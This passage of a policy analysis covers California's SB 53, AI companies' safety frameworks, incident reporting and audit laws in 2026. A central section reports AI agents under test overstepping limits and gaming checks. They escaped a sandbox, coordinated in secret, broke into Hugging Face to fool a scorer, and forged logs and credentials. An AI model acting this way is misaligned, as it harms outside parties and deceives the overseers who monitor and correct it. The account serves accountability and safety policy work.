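Another part of the policy makes OpenAI's interpretation harder to accept. Under the heading of long-range autonomy, the policy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High capability in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch that predates the dispute, interpreted the policy as The Midas Project did, but qualified its interpretation with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode was more certain,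 writing that the policy "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The critics' interpretation is better, though a court could reasonably find the wording unclear.

Even OpenAI's interpretation required a judgment about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company said it had seen no evidence of this, but it had no robust test and relied on substitutes for one. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The system card reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis, though this does not prove that it could carry out an entire attack alone.

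OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to the same model. It assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out, but that the model lacked autonomy because it had not found enough evidence of it. The first assumption led OpenAI to add safeguards against malicious users. Under the second, it did not have to meet its own standard for safeguards against the model itself.

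OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had met that standard anyway. It had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, and thought the results suggested a low risk of misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed a model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the policy. A lawsuit's outcome would probably have depended on the meaning of one sentence. SB 53's good-faith exception would not have settled the matter, because it covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework.

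The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nine months later, the office filed a lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims.

For people who want accountability, the episode is a partial success. The public could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise because the company had published both documents, and OpenAI had to explain itself. But no official publicly decided who was right. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

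### Did the law encourage weaker promises?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its safety policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Most readers understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. A less prominent clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without similar protections.

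In the new version, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the more demanding ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it said were not binding, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change, but came to see it as more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

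When Anthropic published its legal framework in December, it praised SB 53 because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". About two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its pause commitment. SB 53 did not prevent this because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its legal framework. Even in the legal framework, the commitment would have had limited protection, because SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it explains the change.

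Anthropic's stated reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no realistic way for the company to protect models from foreign governments within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He did not think it would be a good idea for one company to do that alone.

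Companies had also begun to loosen their safety policies before Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. In April, OpenAI added a clause that let it reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August, xAI removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had by then released Grok 4, which exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in the draft.

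The law is therefore a poor explanation for the weaker pause commitments, but a better one for why companies now have two sets of documents. A company that might be sued over the framework the law requires has good reason to put its most ambitious promises in a separate document, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said it did so for this reason.

OpenAI's new legal framework, for example, is less specific than the line at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It uses the same description of a High-capability model, under the name "Tier 2", but includes nothing specific about misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" measures and says it "may" consult outside experts. Whatever OpenAI's reason for this wording, watchdogs would find it much harder to bring a similar complaint under the new framework.

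A company can avoid breaking a promise by keeping it, making it vague, or deciding that its model has not reached the level at which the promise applies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy had created the wrong incentives as the company prepared for its higher danger levels, and Williams and Freund explain that admitting a model had reached one could have forced a costly pause. Legal penalties increase the incentive to deny that a model has reached such a level. OpenAI's judgement about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex spared the company from needing more safeguards, though it may have been sincere.

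Accountability-minded lawyers have a good answer to the concern that specific promises expose companies to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues argue that this exposure "reflects the accountability that Frameworks are intended to provide". A company that makes its promises vaguer to avoid lawsuits also gives critics evidence of how much it was willing to guarantee. SB 53's rule on changes helps because Stelling and colleagues found it difficult to tell sensible updates from weaker standards when companies did not explain their revisions.

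The problem is more serious for outcome-minded people, because some evidence suggests that firm commitments work. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's old policy made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation from teams across the company, many with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared obligation. SB 53 could make companies more honest but less careful if it leads them to write fewer such commitments.

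The maximum penalty of $1 million probably limits this effect, because it is too small to make a wealthy company rewrite its whole safety policy. Bad publicity and the risk of having to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit may matter more.

Anthropic gives another reason, unrelated to lawsuits, for being less specific. It said in its new policy that AI was developing too quickly for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests and safeguards it would need. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. These frequent revisions support the claim that detailed rules go out of date quickly, but they also make it hard for outsiders to remember which promise applied to which model.

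### What stays confidential until 2027

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about OpenAI's internal use of the model, the area where SB 53 gives the public the least information. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from that use, Cal OES may have a confidential summary of OpenAI's reasoning that The Midas Project cannot obtain through a public records request.

Companies also leave information out of their public documents. OpenAI's account of its cybersecurity safeguards summarises an internal report, omitting details the company considered useful to attackers. Withholding these is reasonable, but readers have to trust the company's description of what it removed.

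Anthropic's new risk reports suggest that companies could publish more. Williams and Freund think the reports broadly match what SB 53 expects in the confidential summaries. The reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if it decides that they pose significantly greater risks than its public models. They also explain why the company decided to proceed, a requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 before it passed. However, Anthropic decides what to redact, and it has promised outside review only if it heavily redacts a report on an exceptionally capable model.

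From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish totals for whistleblower reports. Neither publication has to cover whether companies followed their frameworks, how much they redacted or what their internal risk summaries contained. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might appear only as one report in the Attorney General's total, and only if a covered employee had raised it with the state.

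## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the limits of mandatory reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53's reporting rules had been in force for six months, but California officials concluded that the rules did not apply. The public learned what had happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and outside researchers who worked within limits they had agreed on with OpenAI.

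### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The company meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet.

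Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Between 10 and 12 July the agents found login details left exposed online, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while a few refused to take part.

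OpenAI (2026) at first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that the agents could pass off a fake solution as a real one.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose model it was. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company made its role public on 21 July.

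OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy use by the agents knocked out the software service, and security staff rebuilt it and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack.

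### Whether SB 53 required a report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | The events of July |
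|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The law's list of catastrophic events includes autonomous cyberattacks, but nobody died and the known damage was far below $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but there was no known injury |
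| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The 24-hour rule did not apply, since a break-in at a company that hosts AI models put nobody in imminent physical danger. The 15-day rule applied only if the incident fell within the deception category. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis, found it unclear whether the incident met all of that category's conditions.

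One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The evidence published in August makes deception much more likely. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries that made it look as though an agent had run a different command. All the false entries the researchers found were small tests of the method.

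The deception must also aim to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI has a reasonable defence here, because in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and marking a test is not obviously monitoring. However, the agents expected the scorer to read their records and catch cheating, which is much closer to monitoring. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, but the law's wording concerns the deception's purpose and does not require it to succeed. The agents also forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal software service, which is a clearer example of using deception to get past controls.

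The law excludes from reporting any deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox rather than deception, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. Their reading seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting almost any deception by a model under test.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Better autonomous hacking makes a future disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and the damage to Hugging Face fell far short of mass injury. The argument for reporting is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for the world. The wording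 is also ambiguous, so a company could argue that the deception has to make a catastrophe more likely, while the state could argue that it only has to reveal more danger than people knew about.

Judging by the evidence published in August, a cautious company would have filed a report, though a court might not have required one. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its deadline for reporting it was 4 August, three weeks before that evidence became public.

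Some press coverage oversimplified the law. KQED omitted deception, writing that developers had to report only incidents that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. It also wrote that the law expressly excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentioned deception but implied that every reportable incident had to happen outside an evaluation. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the test is designed to provoke it.

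Cal OES may have overlooked the deception category too. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI had not met the threshold. According to CalMatters' transcript, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them. She included 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage but not deception, and Snow did not correct her. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that AI companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. That is true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI did not have to report this one.

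Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI's public post of 21 July contained far more. Hugging Face could also have reported the incident, because SB 53 allows reports from the public, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

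### The same facts under European law and SB 1047

The European code of practice covers the incident more clearly. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have given OpenAI until 25 July, counting from the day it learned its models were involved. But the AI Act's narrower definition takes priority, so regulators would probably have to argue that the break-in seriously harmed property or breached laws protecting fundamental rights, such as privacy.

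Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which gives the property argument some support. The privacy argument is weaker, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. OpenAI could also rely on the Act's disputed exemption for research.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, whether or not anyone was injured. These included a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe what happened at OpenAI. The company could still have disputed whether the incident demonstrably increased the risk, much as it could under SB 53.

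SB 1047 might have made the most difference before the attack. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General once they knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI's controls had already failed by late May, when agents reached the internet. A report then would have given the state about six weeks' warning. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the importance of what its team had seen, which it failed to do even in July. A legal duty to report might have given it a reason to set up clearer rules for passing on such warnings, as it promised to do afterwards.

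Whether the bill would have prevented the attack is harder to judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. SB 1047's best-known safeguard, the ability to shut a model down, would have done little by itself because OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

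### What the public learned without a compulsory report

Hugging Face's notice gave other companies practical information before anyone knew who was responsible. It described how the attacker got in and advised users to replace their access credentials. Hugging Face also warned that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. It had to use an open-weight model instead, one that anyone can download and run, on its own computers.

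OpenAI released its account in stages. In its first post, it credited its security team with discovering the activity but did not mention that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's public notice. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the activity only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

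Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives across the AI industry had pressed OpenAI for details and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack. According to Fortune, it published 37 pages of technical findings on 26 August, alongside a 91-page report from the outside researchers.

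Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but let them use its models for free, and they estimated that they used about $400,000 worth.

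The researchers agreed to limits before they started. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how well the company responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the researchers could state whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where they noted a gap. One gap concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

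The three researchers had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The investigation was still very useful to outcome-minded people, because it showed how agents with separate tasks had organised themselves and corrected the early story about stolen answers. But it left out the company's own conduct, which accountability-minded people care about. Calvin praised the researchers' work but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

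OpenAI filled part of that gap itself. It admitted that it had handled early warnings poorly, and calculated that its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning, had it been running on these tests, would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. The admission was frank, but outsiders could not check it. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and began requiring such monitoring for tests of its more capable models that use tools.

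Other information came out without OpenAI's help. Mission Local cited a Reuters report linking the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A September letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) described outside researchers' evidence that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated through a hijacked site for weeks. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for the agents' logs but did not get them, and a follow-up letter published by his office called the company's reply "insufficient".

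### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its model Claude had entered real organisations' systems. An outside firm that ran the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, so Claude reached those systems without escaping from a sandbox. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The real organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets, and Claude carried on as if they were part of the exercise.

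This is good evidence that disclosure can reduce risk, because one company's disclosure of its mistake led another to find and fix its own. It also favours public disclosure over confidential reports. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic might never have checked, much as TWA never heard about United's near miss in 1974.

Meta also disclosed that its AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the company disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, KQED reported. Snow told legislators that the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

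In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 would not have shortened that delay even if it had covered the false tip. Its 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later than one that monitors them well. In the OpenAI incident, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, so the 15 days would not yet have started. A reporting deadline is much more useful alongside a duty to look for incidents, which the European code has and SB 53 lacks.

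Voluntary disclosure also makes the most open companies look the most dangerous. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had disclosed no similar incidents, which did not mean none had happened. Arnold and Llerena warned that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce that disadvantage.

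### The August hearing and the Attorney General's lawsuit

Two Assembly committees had scheduled their hearing on AI and cybersecurity before the incidents became public. Legislators used it to ask whether SB 53 was working. John Lindsay of OpenAI said he could not yet classify the incident legally, and offered to follow up once the company finished its investigation. Guru suggested that legislators might need to lower the computing threshold, since one of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

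Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its online portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether any reports had arrived. He also said Cal OES had begun briefing developers on their duties and was still writing procedures for handling reports, seven months after the law took effect. Bauer-Kahan concluded that OpenAI's voluntary report would probably be more helpful than anything the state received under SB 53.

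State attorneys general used broader powers. On 4 August several of them wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They relied on the early account that the agents had been trying to steal an answer key, which shows how much officials depended on the companies' first versions of events. The Alabama Attorney General later issued a subpoena to establish whether OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe had violated state law.

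California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The state blamed the attack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026), and Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, a traditional subject of consumer protection law, and asks a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

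The lawsuit could provide more accountability than SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI agreed to the outside researchers' questions in advance, but it cannot choose what a subpoena covers. A court can also pass judgement and impose consequences. However, the state sued four months after the attack, and only because the public already knew about it. States can use general laws like those behind this suit to punish a company or make it change, but these laws don't alert officials to an incident that the company keeps secret.

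### Choosing what triggers a report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, so an incident that falls outside one state's reporting law falls outside the others too. They criticise the definition for requiring a company to know too much before it reports. It may take a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer and whether its behaviour showed increased risk, but a main purpose of reporting is to let officials decide whether to investigate.

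The table applies some possible triggers to the incidents of 2026.

| What triggers a report | OpenAI's warnings in May | The Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or catastrophic damage | No | No | No | Misses near misses |
| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Arguable | No | Depends on facts that may take weeks to establish |
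| Any attempt by a model to cheat on a test | Probably | Yes | No | Produces far too many reports |
| A model gets internet access that its developer meant to deny | Yes | Yes | Yes | Includes many harmless mistakes |
| A model enters an outsider's systems without permission | No | Yes | Yes | Comes after the break-in |

Officials could easily receive too many reports. METR had found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so if a law covered every attempt, officials would struggle to find the serious cases. A rule that covered unauthorised internet access would be easier to define. It would have applied to both companies' incidents and to OpenAI's warnings in May, when a report could still have helped. But companies would also have to report some trivial errors, such as a badly configured test that no model exploited.

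Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing this burden by matching the length of the report to the seriousness of the event. A broad range of surprising behaviour or security failures could require a short notice, and a narrower group could require detailed answers. Theft of a model or loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, so that engineers would not have to write a long document while dealing with a break-in.

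Officials also need the right details once they decide to investigate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argued that investigators should look at the tools an agent could use and at its written reasoning, which had revealed one OpenAI agent's plan to cheat on a test. The investigation at OpenAI supports this, because without the agents' reasoning the researchers could not easily have discovered that the agents were trying to fool the scorer. The short report required by SB 53 does not have to include an agent's tools or its reasoning.

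Gomez and colleagues found that treating each event separately can hide a pattern. At OpenAI, a stray message in May, an outage in early July and a break-in a week later together showed agents repeatedly getting around the same controls. Viewed separately, the events might have looked like three unrelated problems.

Companies have a legitimate reason to want incident details kept secret. The agents used several previously unknown software flaws, and a report describing them before they were fixed would have helped criminals. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the public records law and tells officials to consider security before sharing them. A brief first notice, followed by technical details once the flaws were fixed, would reduce the danger further. But too much secrecy would stop other developers from learning about the problem, so officials would also need to publish warnings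 without the sensitive details.

A badly designed rule could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search old logs, and a company that expected a penalty for every late discovery might not search. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company cannot avoid reporting by doing less testing. People who prioritise accountability may dislike the anonymity for the same reason they are uncomfortable with immunity for pilots. Anonymity would be easier to accept for minor events than for a break-in at another company.

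Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to adjust the definitions as officials learn which events matter. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". But the Department of Technology's annual review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to change that definition without advice from the review.

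## From disclosure towards audits and shutdown powers, August to December 2026

After the summer's incidents, politicians and AI companies that had resisted strict safety rules began asking for them. By December 2026 Illinois had a law requiring outside audits, California had passed two laws on auditors, and a state report had recommended letting California shut down dangerous models. These measures built on earlier disclosure laws. But California's legislature had already voted for audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, so those laws may also have delayed them.

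### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for possible serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

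OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack but doesn't clearly cover a model that sabotages its developer's research without touching anyone else's systems. The duty to monitor is the more valuable part, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to look for incidents.

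OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and Nathan Calvin of Encode found its new account of that history "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, writing that policymakers often don't realise a model can be dangerous before its release and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

Other people suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra staff, technology and review committees would cost smaller developers more and could become a "moat" around established companies (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter to Newsom, which argued for fewer state rules. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

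The argument that regulation protects large developers from smaller competitors is weak while most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI had more to gain against its large rivals. It had put its largest planned training run on hold, and its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A Google DeepMind employee who doubted that voluntary restraint would spread asked Business Insider, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A legal duty would impose similar burdens on every large developer. That would suit both OpenAI and outcome-minded people, who have most to fear from the least careful company.

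The request arrived in the last days of the legislative session, too late to have much chance. On 4 September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that independent third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). None of their three laws gives officials a way to slow a company down. The legislators said the framework would not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

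### Illinois requires audits

The move towards audits began before the summer's incidents. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which KTVU called the first law in the country to require outside safety audits. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares it with SB 53. Both SB 53 and SB 315 make developers with revenue above $500 million publish and follow a frontier AI framework, but SB 315 also makes them hire a third party each year to check whether they have complied with the law.

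The auditor can see any material that it reasonably needs, and its report must cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied;
- any material deviation, with the reasons for it;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out;
- the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read it in full, and the company must publish a summary.

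California's legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Such an audit would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's records would have had to give an opinion on whether the company had broken its framework.

A compliance audit checks only whether a company has kept its own promises. If its framework promises just "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor may find little to criticise. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it leaves the same gap in incident reporting. The law therefore does more for people who want companies to be accountable than for people who want a minimum level of safety.

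OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that outside testing would probably be required by law eventually, but that nobody yet knew which standards to use. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed high safety standards. He also wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

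Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators read a company's unredacted risk report and publish their disagreements with it. The evaluators would also comment on whether the company's redactions were justified. SB 53 has no comparable provisions.

### California's two laws on auditors

The Assembly committee's staff listed four California bills from the 2025–26 session that had lost their audit requirements: SB 53, two bills on companion chatbots and one on biased AI in health care. They thought a letter from business groups might explain why. The groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no full set of standards and no system for disciplining bad auditors. Staff concluded that legislators needed to settle who could audit an AI company, and by what standards, before they could require audits.

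On 9 September Newsom signed two laws intended to settle this, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". In July, staff had described these organizations as "super-auditors" able to judge whether an AI system goes well beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

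Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If state law requires only a published plan, an auditor can check little more than whether the company published and followed it. The two laws will therefore do little about catastrophic risk until legislators add an audit requirement and a standard for auditors to apply.

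### Whether the 2025 coalition held

SB 813 is a partial test of whether the groups that supported disclosure also wanted independent checks. The table compares the Senate's list for SB 53 with the Assembly committee's 1 July 2026 list for SB 813.

| | SB 53, September 2025 | SB 813, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting organisations | 48 | 10, plus two that wanted amendments |
| AI safety groups | 16 | Few, but including Encode and the Secure AI Project, which wanted amendments |
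| Children's and youth groups | 4 | 2 |
| Unions | 3 | None |
| Opposing organisations | 8 | 3, one of which would accept an amended bill |

SB 813's shorter list of supporters still included groups from both camps. Encode, the Secure AI Project, Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and Mothers Against Media Addiction had all supported SB 53 too. The list did not include the unions or Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 53 mainly for its public computing cluster. None of SB 53's known supporters appeared among SB 813's opponents.

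The difference in numbers is probably due more to the bills' contents than to a split. SB 813 was a technical bill about who may inspect AI systems, and it offered the unions neither CalCompute seats nor whistleblower protection. The list also dates from a committee hearing two months before the end of the session, when some groups may not yet have taken a position. Still, the difference suggests that the broad coalition of 2025 depended partly on SB 53's other provisions.

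Encode is an AI safety group, but the change it requested concerned accountability. The bill before the committee would have created a seven-member commission to write auditing standards, with the governor appointing most of the members. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of them so that no single branch of government had too much influence. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give each house one appointment.

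TechNet and CalChamber were again the main opponents. TechNet argued that companies could face conflicting standards because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions. CalChamber doubted that the commission's seven members could know enough about fields as different as health care and transport. It also warned that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without the usual public consultation. That procedural objection is reasonable, but CalChamber had also co-signed the letter complaining that AI auditors had no standards, which this bill would create.

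By then, the largest developers were less opposed than the trade associations. Xinhua reported that OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, while the Business Software Alliance opposed both. A company preparing for national rules may want an early say in how auditors work, but a trade association has to represent many companies that would rather not have auditors at all.

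### The state report of 18 November

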